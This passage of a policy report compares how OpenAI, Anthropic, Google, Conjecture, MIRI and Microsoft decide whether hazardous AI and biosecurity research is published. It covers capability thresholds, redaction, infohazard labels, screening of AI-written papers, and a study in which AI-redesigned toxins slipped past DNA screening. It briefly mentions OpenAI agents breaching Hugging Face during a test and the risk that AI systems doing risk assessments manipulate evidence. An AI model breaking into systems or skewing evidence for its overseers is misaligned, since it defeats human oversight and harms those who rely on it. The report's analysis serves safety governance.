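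The training-data paper is an example of this mismatch. It described a way to extract personal information from a language model, which could help developers prevent leaks and help others exploit them. After more than 100 emails, the reported edits had changed the tone, the legal claims and the mentions of Google, but none of them would have made the attack harder to carry out. A security reviewer would have asked whether the developers of vulnerable models had been warned and whether the paper printed real people's details.

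The list is more useful for harms such as surveillance and discrimination. A team planning to infer people's political affiliation from their photographs could learn early that the project was a bad idea. For these harms, the policy's main mistake was the choice of advisers, and Google could have added experts in privacy or human rights without changing the list.

DeepMind's embargo would apply to a different set of papers. A new method for training more capable models has commercial value, and it can also help a careless or malicious developer catch up. Holding such a paper for six months delays that developer as well as DeepMind's competitors, so a commercial rule sometimes reduces risk unintentionally. But the embargo would miss a dangerous paper with no commercial value, such as a study of how to remove the safeguards from an obsolete model that people still use. The flaw-finding paper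 might also pass easily, since a result that makes Gemini look impressive is good publicity.

The embargo is hardest to defend for papers on the weaknesses of AI models. Customers and outside safety researchers need to know where a model fails, and an unflattering comparison with a rival is often a good way to find out. Delay is legitimate when the weakness is a security hole that criminals could use before the developer repairs it. In that case the developer needs to hear about the problem immediately, and the release date should depend on the repair, which might take a week or a year. A fixed six-month wait does not alert the developer, and it can hold a paper back long after a quick repair or release it while the hole is still open.

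## OpenAI and Anthropic: model capability levels and what gets published

Google never published the level of risk at which a paper had to go to its executives. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a safety policy with thresholds specific enough for outsiders to debate, but the thresholds apply to AI models. Neither has published a matching rule for papers, so outsiders can only infer from examples how a model's capability level affects whether research about it gets published.

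Both policies are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes frameworks of this kind as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Levels for biology, cyberattacks and AI research

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

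Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Three fall within OpenAI's areas. The fourth concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.

| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people | One threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, another for replacing the rare experts needed for new ones |
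| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale, for example by automating them from start to finish | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploits them without human guidance | None |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation |

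Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most carefully specified. The model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons must be able to cause harm at least as bad as COVID-19.

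Reviewers of papers could borrow this form by asking whether a paper would save such a team from hiring the specialist, compared with what the team could already read elsewhere. People can answer that more precisely than whether a paper is dangerous, which tends to get vague answers. Experts may still disagree, but they will be answering the same question.

OpenAI began to revise its framework in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security test. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The same day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that the company's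 new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 version did not yet specify safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI therefore had to decide on them while a Critical model was already in development. A lab that writes thresholds for papers could make the same mistake by defining the highest tier precisely without deciding what its reviewers may do with papers in that tier.

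### How to tell whether AI research has doubled in pace

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research involves doubling the rate of progress, which means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods. Their effective computing power then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Over two such years it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so a company that doubled its pace would achieve an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

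To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the change. A speedup that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips would not meet the threshold.

Anthropic has clarified this definition twice since February 2026, when the wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double progress. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress constant. It also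 conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing from the next day, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

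The difference could affect what Anthropic has to show outsiders. Under its policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. A heavily redacted report on such a model's risks must go to an outside reviewer. It is unclear whether that duty applies if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has.

### Who advises and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments at OpenAI, oversees the company's risk framework and recommends safeguards. Management makes the final decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before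 release. OpenAI says it may take its determinations to the advisory group, so this step sounds optional.

The main product of Anthropic's process is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold some power over the company independently of its investors.

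Anthropic may sometimes justify going ahead partly because competitors would create similar risks anyway. If that argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This escalation threshold is unusual because it depends on the kind of argument the company makes, regardless of the level of risk.

The same rule would suit papers well. Authors often defend a risky paper by saying that someone else will soon publish the result. They are sometimes right, but they have an interest in believing it, and the claim is hard to check. A lab could let authors make this argument on condition that the paper then goes to the next tier, where someone who knows the competing work can judge how soon the same result is likely to appear.

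| Question | OpenAI, for models | Anthropic, for models and Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| What raises the flag? | Evidence that a model may reach High or Critical | Evidence that a model may cross a threshold, or the date of the next report |
| Who assesses first? | Internal evaluators, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Internal subject experts |
| Who decides? | Management, with oversight from a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the trust as well |
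| What happens if nobody acts? | The model stays at its current stage | No general default published for models |
| How long does it take? | No time limit published | No limit for the decision; outside reviewers of a report have 30 days |

Leaders can also stop work that the thresholds would allow. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

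### What a model's level means for a paper

A lab could easily use these levels to decide which papers to escalate. Once OpenAI has designated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, a reviewer who finds Astra in a paper's methods section knows to call in a security specialist. Authors know which model they used, and the choice of model is much harder to disguise than the importance of a result.

But a paper's hazard depends on what readers can do with it, which a model's capability level does not measure. A study of how well Astra translates poetry would raise a flag and waste a few minutes of a specialist's time. The worse error is that a paper about a weak model could pass without a flag even though it describes a method that works equally well on stronger ones.

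The two policies would also treat the hypothetical paper on finding software flaws differently. OpenAI's reviewers could look up the model's capability level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no such level, so its reviewers would need another trigger for escalation. They may well have one, since the company already withholds details of unrepaired software flaws.

A paper may also cite a model whose capability level is not yet settled. OpenAI took two weeks to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was. A rule for papers should therefore use the highest level that the lab has not ruled out. Anthropic has found that ruling levels out is getting harder. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

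### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download and retrain such models, and the developer cannot take them back. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the larger gpt-oss model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, they had it practise on "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

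The retrained models performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what an attacker could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI described the review in the document that accompanied the models. It gave a draft of the paper and unpublished information about the training data and methods to three outside reviewers: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The Safety Advisory Group looked at the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training.

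This review covered whether the method was sound and whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI did not explain who answered the separate question of whether the paper was safe to publish. The paper outlines a way to turn an open model toward harmful uses. The model's low capability level is a poor measure of that hazard, because an attacker could apply the same approach to a stronger open model released a year later.

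Publishing was probably still the right decision. Retraining a model was already a standard technique, so attackers learned little from the general idea, and other developers learned how to test their own models before releasing them. Much would depend on whether the training data was published too, since it would save an attacker far more work than the description. But a lab that screened papers only by the model's capability level would have released this one without anyone weighing these points.

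### Anthropic's redacted reports

Anthropic's policy comes close to a public rule for what a document may leave out, but it covers only the company's own Risk Reports. Anthropic may redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or someone's privacy, to keep information from people who could use it to cause harm, or for reasons the policy does not list. Since July 2026 Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason, though it warns that many of these reasons will be very general.

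Under Google's embargo, outsiders could not tell whether commercial or safety concerns had delayed a paper. Readers of an Anthropic report should at least be able to see that the company removed something, and perhaps why.

The policy also sets a threshold at which redactions can trigger outside review. A report is "significantly redacted" if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that readers of the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each make that judgement. If such a report covers highly capable models, at least one outside reviewer must read a nearly unredacted version. Anthropic cannot withhold material from this reviewer just because it is sensitive or might leak.

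Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report with redactions, and SecureBio read the unredacted version. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's review of a draft, because a reader of the full text can judge whether the redacted passages would change the conclusions. SecureBio is best known for its work on biology, but Anthropic's risk assessments also cover automated research and sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic later clarified that it could divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them reviewed each part.

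The outside reviewer has influence but no veto. Its comments are public, and it can criticise Anthropic's conduct as long as it does not disclose confidential information. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, and since April the trust has had to approve the choice. At least 200 employees must also receive the unredacted report, so a large group inside the company would notice a misleading redaction. These employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy.

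The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. Readers can learn more from this disagreement than from a simple endorsement because it shows which part of the case the reviewer found weak.

In November 2026 Anthropic had to make a similar decision about a report by METR, which it had invited to study how fast its research was advancing. It had given METR scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made it harder for others to check METR's work.

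McCandlish said he wouldn't reveal exactly what was driving the speedup because the information was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason follows from Anthropic's own policy. If rapid automated research is dangerous enough to need a threshold, then instructions for achieving it are an information hazard. But that reason also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. An outsider could test it by asking whether Anthropic would let a trusted safety group with no product to sell read the redacted passages. In this case METR had seen sensitive internal data, so at least one outside group could form its own view.

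None of these rules applies to ordinary research papers. If a scientist at Anthropic is told to cut half of a paper on a training method, no published policy entitles them to a reason or an outside opinion.

### Unwelcome findings about the economy

Some triggers are not in any written policy. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI could harm the economy. At least two members of the economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should also build solutions to hard problems, because it was the one putting AI into the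 world. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team did rigorous work, including on possible disruptions, and that OpenAI had expanded its research since hiring a chief economist. If the employees are right, the trigger was an unwelcome result, like the comparisons that DeepMind's embargo reportedly blocked. Outsiders cannot count the papers stopped by an unwritten trigger, because researchers soon learn not to propose them. OpenAI could disprove the claim quite easily by publishing a few unflattering findings.

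### When machines write the papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not made public, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In September it had used the same model in a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI cautioned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

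Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, which helps when no human has time to check, but it can't assess whether the theorem is hazardous. Most mathematics is harmless, but a much faster way to factor large numbers would threaten the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages, and the proof would still pass Lean. OpenAI described how it checked the results for correctness but did not make clear whether or how anyone had screened them for hazards.

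The size of this release alone would make most of the procedures in the previous sections unworkable. It was about 40 times as large as the research output that OpenAI listed for all of 2022. If a specialist spent an hour on each manuscript, reading them all would take 722 hours, so OpenAI would need nine specialists working full time to finish within a two-week review period. An hour is optimistic for a mathematics research paper, since an expert can spend days on a single proof.

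Self-assessment works poorly too, because the person who set the task may not have read the paper, let alone its appendix. The model can fill out a hazard questionnaire, but a lab has little reason to trust its answers more than a human author's.

One solution is to screen the questions before the model starts working. Somebody can read a list of 722 problems in an afternoon and pull out the ones about encryption. This takes far less time than reading the solutions, and it catches dangerous projects before they produce results. It works best if the model sticks to the problems on the list. If the model chooses its own problems or finds something unexpected, its work would need a second check at the end.

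That second check will probably have to involve other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. But Anthropic also warns in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and that developers should then consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. Even an honest model may miss a hazard in its own paper for the same reasons it missed it while writing. A model from a different developer would be a better screener, though the lab would then have to show an unpublished and possibly hazardous paper to a competitor's system.

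People can check the screener by reading a random sample of the papers it passed. Suppose it passed 700 papers, 10 of them hazardous, and human reviewers read 70. They would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one hazardous paper and learning that the screener was failing. If only one paper were hazardous, the chance of finding it would be just 10%. Sampling can therefore show that a screener is bad, but it can't guarantee that a particular batch is safe.

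The default matters more as the number of papers grows. If the lab releases every unflagged paper, it will publish hundreds that no person has read. If it holds papers until someone reads them, the backlog may never clear. Holding unread papers in pure mathematics would do little harm, since few people suffer if a theorem is published six months late, and the lab can release the papers in batches as reviewers finish them.

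AI research is a harder case, because delay hurts the lab and hazards are more likely. Critics of Anthropic quoted by thezvi note that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If models start writing up that work, the hold would apply to the papers Anthropic most wants to use, and its staff would be under pressure to shorten it. A lab could relieve some of this pressure by sharing its models' findings internally while the papers are held, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

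## Conjecture and MIRI: secrecy decided before the paper exists

Google and OpenAI mostly screen research once there is a paper or a model to review, but two much smaller organisations start earlier. Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, labels each project as secret, private or public when it begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal unless somebody chose to release them.

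Both organisations put their rules in writing. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the company's document word for word, except for a passage on computer security. MIRI explained its reasons at length but said much less about procedure.

### What Conjecture wants to hide

Conjecture is concerned about faster progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Its policy does not cover biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it explicitly excludes damage to the company's reputation, which was a large part of Google's sensitive topics review.

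Conjecture lists five disclosures that it presumes to be hazardous. Three are code that trains neural networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific theory that leads to such a technique. The other two involve no new knowledge. Staff must not let outsiders learn that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster, or that it is interested in doing so, because this would draw other developers' attention to the technique.

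A reviewer looking for dangerous discoveries would miss those last two, since every method in the paper might already be published. But readers need to know which methods a paper used to repeat the work, so the rule could make some papers impossible to check.

Beyond the short list, there is a much broader outcome-based trigger, under which any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start as a secret. Almost any research on how AI systems work could conceivably do that, so how much work employees label secret would depend heavily on how cautious they are.

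Conjecture's policy is narrow in other respects. It would hold back the invented paper on a model that finds software flaws if the paper revealed a cheaper way to train the model, but not for helping attackers.

### The three labels

Staff may discuss a secret project only with individuals on a written list, which can include outsiders. They may discuss a private project only with certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at one other safety organisation. They may discuss a public project with anyone, although Conjecture still asks them to be discreet. Conjecture discourages the private label because it is hard to say exactly who belongs to a group.

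Each label covers a whole project or code repository. Staff can keep track of a few secret projects more easily than a hundred secret ideas, but harmless details become secret along with the dangerous ones. Members of a project can agree in writing to share particular details more widely.

When a project starts, its leader meets an appointed coordinator to discuss what the project covers, what people have already written about it, who knows about it and who should. They then choose a label. Any employee can ask to start a project as a secret. The coordinator should normally agree, and must justify a refusal.

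Anyone can propose changing a label later, but it is much easier to tighten one than to loosen it. To make a project secret, the proposer must persuade the coordinator and usually the project leader. To move it from secret to private, every member and the coordinator must agree. To make it public, every member must agree again, and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must also approve. Conjecture's outside advisers could therefore stop a release, whereas Anthropic's outside reviewer can only criticise a Risk Report.

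Conjecture explains its short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Requiring unanimous approval creates a similar problem for release. If each member of a ten-person project is 95% likely to approve a harmless paper, all ten will approve it only about 60% of the time. Both figures assume that people act independently, and a team whose members can persuade a doubter will reach agreement more often. Still, the rule makes a large project harder to release than a small one that is equally hazardous.

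### The access document and the coordinator

Every secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which details they may share more widely. Conjecture acknowledges that the document is itself a small security risk. Only project members can open it. People who leave the project are kept on a separate list, since they still know the secret.

A member who wants to add someone talks to the project leader first and then tells the other members, who can object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. Otherwise, the coordinator can still veto the addition, but should do so only because of private information about why adding that person would be a bad idea.

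The coordinator is Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, who has access to every secret and private project. The original policy lists three colleagues who would succeed him, in order. Conjecture wanted staff to have one person to consult about hazards, and it wanted whoever runs the company to know everything it is working on.

The coordinator also decides whether a leak was deliberate. If it was, the company dismisses the person responsible, however senior. If Leahy is the suspect, the next in line handles the case and may call in outside reviewers. Conjecture treats honest mistakes leniently and asks employees to report them quickly.

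### Advice for doubtful cases

Conjecture gives its staff example situations, which it describes as guidance, not policy. In one, an employee on a public project thinks of an experiment that might also make AI systems more capable. Conjecture suggests that the employee talk privately to the project leader or the coordinator and, if they can't tell whether it would, assume that the risk is real. They can then set up a separate secret project to find out, while the original project continues. If the experiment proves safe, they can make it public.

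If the chance of a hazard is very small and the idea would help safety research, the employee can discuss it openly. Conjecture reasons that there is always some small probability of harm and a policy has to be practical. It does not define "very small" numerically, so the employee has to judge whether the chance is small enough.

Employees must follow the process even under time pressure. An employee who meets someone with a brilliant idea related to a secret project can listen but must not share anything about the project in return, even if the two may never meet again. An employee who accidentally reveals something should talk to the project leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who heard it, because asking them to keep it quiet also reveals that it matters.

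### Why MIRI reversed the default

MIRI studied the theory behind alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It was cautious about publishing even before 2018. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that it "tried paranoidly" to make sure its work on logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and the work involved no practical engineering.

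In November 2018, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2018 Update* that most results would now stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. Other staff wrote parts of the announcement.

One reason was that researchers were censoring their own thoughts. They knew that an insight about alignment might also help somebody build more powerful AI, and they rarely had time to work out whether it would, so they avoided such ideas altogether. Soares feared that these ideas might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. At MIRI retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, researchers reported that they could think more freely. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only if they wanted to publish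 it.

The evidence for this effect is weak because it consists of reports from MIRI's own researchers, including Soares. A retreat may also help people think for unrelated reasons, such as fewer interruptions. But the effect is plausible, and reviewers would not see this harm from screening, because ideas that people are afraid to think about never become papers to review.

Another reason was that nobody could predict which insights would speed up AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by computing a lower and an upper bound, which makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop machine learning. MIRI should publish its theory as widely as possible if it turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but publishing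 might do harm if it was more like probability theory. Soares thought it could take years to tell, and therefore accepted that some delays might be very long.

He also argued that the work was not yet of much use to others. Michael Faraday wrote hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations. Writing for outsiders also took time, and worrying about how the work would look to them was distracting.

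### Arguing upward for release

MIRI keeps research private unless someone finds a reason to release it, whereas a reviewer usually needs a reason to stop a paper. MIRI therefore treats all work as flagged from the start, and escalation means asking for permission to publish.

This changes what authors gain by keeping quiet about a hazard. If papers are published by default, an author who doesn't mention one may never face a reviewer. Under default secrecy, the author has to ask to publish, so somebody considers every paper before its release. However, a researcher with a useful but minor result may decide that arguing for publication isn't worth the effort.

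The procedure could easily burden even a small institute, and MIRI seems to have allowed shortcuts. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a new recruit wrote that MIRI had agreed to treat the recruit's entire research agenda as an exception. A MIRI staff member commented that if everybody working on a programme thinks it should obviously be public, it should be, without "a bunch of bureaucracy". The policy was meant to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing, not to overrule those who had thought the matter through.

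The same commenter warned that social incentives in machine learning favour publishing, so many people would conclude that their work was obviously safe when the evidence didn't support it. The shortcut works only if researchers feel no pressure to publish, and they would feel a lot at a company where promotions depend on papers.

A larger organisation would also struggle with the number of requests. Under MIRI's rule, Google would have had to justify publishing each of its hundreds of papers a year or exempt whole fields in advance.

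| Question | Conjecture, 2022 | MIRI, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What raises the flag? | A chance that a project could speed up AI progress | Nothing needs to; work is internal unless exempt |
| Who assesses first? | The project leader and the coordinator, when the project starts | The researchers, at least in obvious cases |
| Who decides on release? | Every project member and outside advisers, plus the coordinator if the project is secret | Not published |
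| What happens if nobody acts? | The project keeps its label | The result stays internal |
| How long does it take? | No limit published | No limit published |

### The price of secrecy

Soares expected the policy to hurt MIRI considerably. MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, find it harder to recruit people and raise money, and be less able to help others working on the same problems. He planned to make up for some of the lost recruitment, and the loss to other researchers didn't worry him much, since few of them used MIRI's theories. He expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full.

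Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the secret project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project sought new foundations for AI that would be easier to align. Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had done the work badly. If the work had been public, outside readers might have helped answer that question or asked it sooner. Openness would not necessarily have saved the project, since MIRI was also pessimistic about most of the approaches other researchers had published.

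The failure also shows that the policy lacked a step for reconsidering old work. A result may be worth releasing once its owners abandon it, so that nobody else spends three years on the same idea, but Soares did not describe any point at which MIRI would review what it had withheld. Setting a review date for every withheld result would have fixed this with little effort.

Secrecy also deprives researchers of credit. Soares listed drawbacks for MIRI, but a researcher who leaves after several years on a secret project has little to show the next employer. Some of MIRI's staff were in roughly this position when they left in 2020 as the institute changed direction. The private repository that Wasil and colleagues proposed would not help much with a job application.

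Conjecture paid more attention to the emotional toll of secrecy. It considered not assigning anybody solely to secret projects and letting employees tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret, but promised neither. It also said it should lean towards not hiring people who find secrets hard to keep. It wanted employees to lose "zero social capital" inside the company for keeping secrets, but that doesn't help their reputation outside it.

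Both policies also leave the judgement to a few people. At Conjecture, the coordinator, who is also the chief executive, helps label every project, settles disputes about who may know, and rules on leaks. The company answers that his reputation is at stake, and that staff discuss the policy every quarter and can suggest changes. But employees who know nothing about a secret project can hardly judge whether he labelled it correctly. He is busy and has no deadline for replying, so a project could wait a long time for him to approve a new collaborator.

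### Whether the policies still apply

Conjecture still had its policy on its website in August 2026. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a later version of the same text, gives the line of succession by job title and no longer names possible outside advisers. The original had suggested four AI safety researchers, none of whom had yet confirmed. The revision looks hasty, because one passage still has the old names and another refers to a list of trusted outsiders that is no longer there. The policy is probably still formally in force, but Conjecture has not published the results of its quarterly reviews, so it is hard to tell how closely staff follow it.

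MIRI's nondisclosure policy is still in place, but most of the work it was meant for has ended. At the end of 2020, most of MIRI's research was still "nondisclosed-by-default". In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, because it doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. It now describes alignment research as a fairly small part of its activities. Its Technical Governance Team publishes openly, including a November 2025 proposal for an international agreement to limit AI training.

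MIRI does not seem to have withdrawn the 2018 rule. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader objected that withholding work was a poor way to raise money from the public, and asked MIRI to disclose at least the hours spent on its secret projects and what kind of projects they were. An employee replied that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago", but that it had a different reason for not publishing a complete list of its outputs and budget. The employee said MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one.

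When MIRI announced the policy, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment would be useful because it would produce data about the consequences. Outsiders have learned little from it because they have no count of what MIRI withheld, or why.

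## Two hazardous findings: redesigned toxins and unpatched software flaws

Microsoft and Anthropic each made a discovery that outsiders had to act on, so unlike Conjecture and MIRI, they could not keep their findings secret indefinitely. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could rewrite the genes of known toxins so that companies that make DNA to order no longer recognised them. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found security flaws in software that Anthropic does not control. Both companies had to tell some people quickly while keeping the details from everyone else.

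### A test of DNA screening

Biologists often order genes from companies that manufacture DNA. Many of these companies check who the customer is and compare the order with known toxins and viruses. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recalls asking whether someone could use freely available AI tools to get a toxin past that comparison. The tools would have to change the toxin's sequence substantially while keeping its shape, which largely determines its effect.

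Horvitz wanted an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023, so his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin on a computer. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the sequences through their screening software, which missed nearly all of them.

### Who heard about it, and in what order

Microsoft told the suppliers first, dealing directly with their chief executives and chief scientists, according to the company's *The Paraphrase Project*. Horvitz and Wittmann then showed their paper to a few trusted contacts, some in the US government. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

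Horvitz next consulted Microsoft's security executives, who pointed him to how software companies handle emergencies. A small response team works out a fix in confidence, and the affected organisations learn of the problem and the fix together. In this case, the team included makers of screening software and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

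The team needed a rule for whom to admit, and reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. The rule is practical, but it doesn't account for motive, and a skilled person who had never thought of the experiment would still learn that it works.

Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, about the weakness and the fix. The wider study first became public in December 2024 in the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The full paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the workshop.

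Very little of that time went to the repair. Wittmann says the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two, and that he and his colleagues wrote the first paper within a month. They then spent 18 months to nearly two years deciding what to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work on tests and patches, which probably includes the later, more general fix. A fixed two-week review period would have been far too short for this paper, so a lab that sets one for ordinary flags needs a different period for its highest tier.

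### What the study found

A patch for one toxin proved little, so the team repeated the test with 72 proteins. Of these, 62 were toxins under export controls or similar restrictions, and ten came from viruses. They generated roughly 70,000 variants and used computer predictions to estimate which were most likely to work like the originals.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025) describes work with four commercial DNA suppliers. Before the screening tools were updated, their results varied, and some flagged hardly any of the variants most likely to work. After the update, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

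Nobody made the proteins, so the number that would be poisonous is unknown. The danger may be smaller than the figures suggest, but the team could have found out only by making new toxins.

The patch also has limits that affect how much of the paper is safe to publish. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) points out that screening by DNA suppliers is mostly voluntary and that standards vary. A customer refused by one company might find another with older software or none. Every variant in the study also started from a protein that experts already knew to be dangerous. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author, expects newer tools to design proteins with no close natural relative, which would be much harder to recognise. James Diggans of Twist, another co-author, would like the study repeated every six months.

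### How IBBIS came to hold the details

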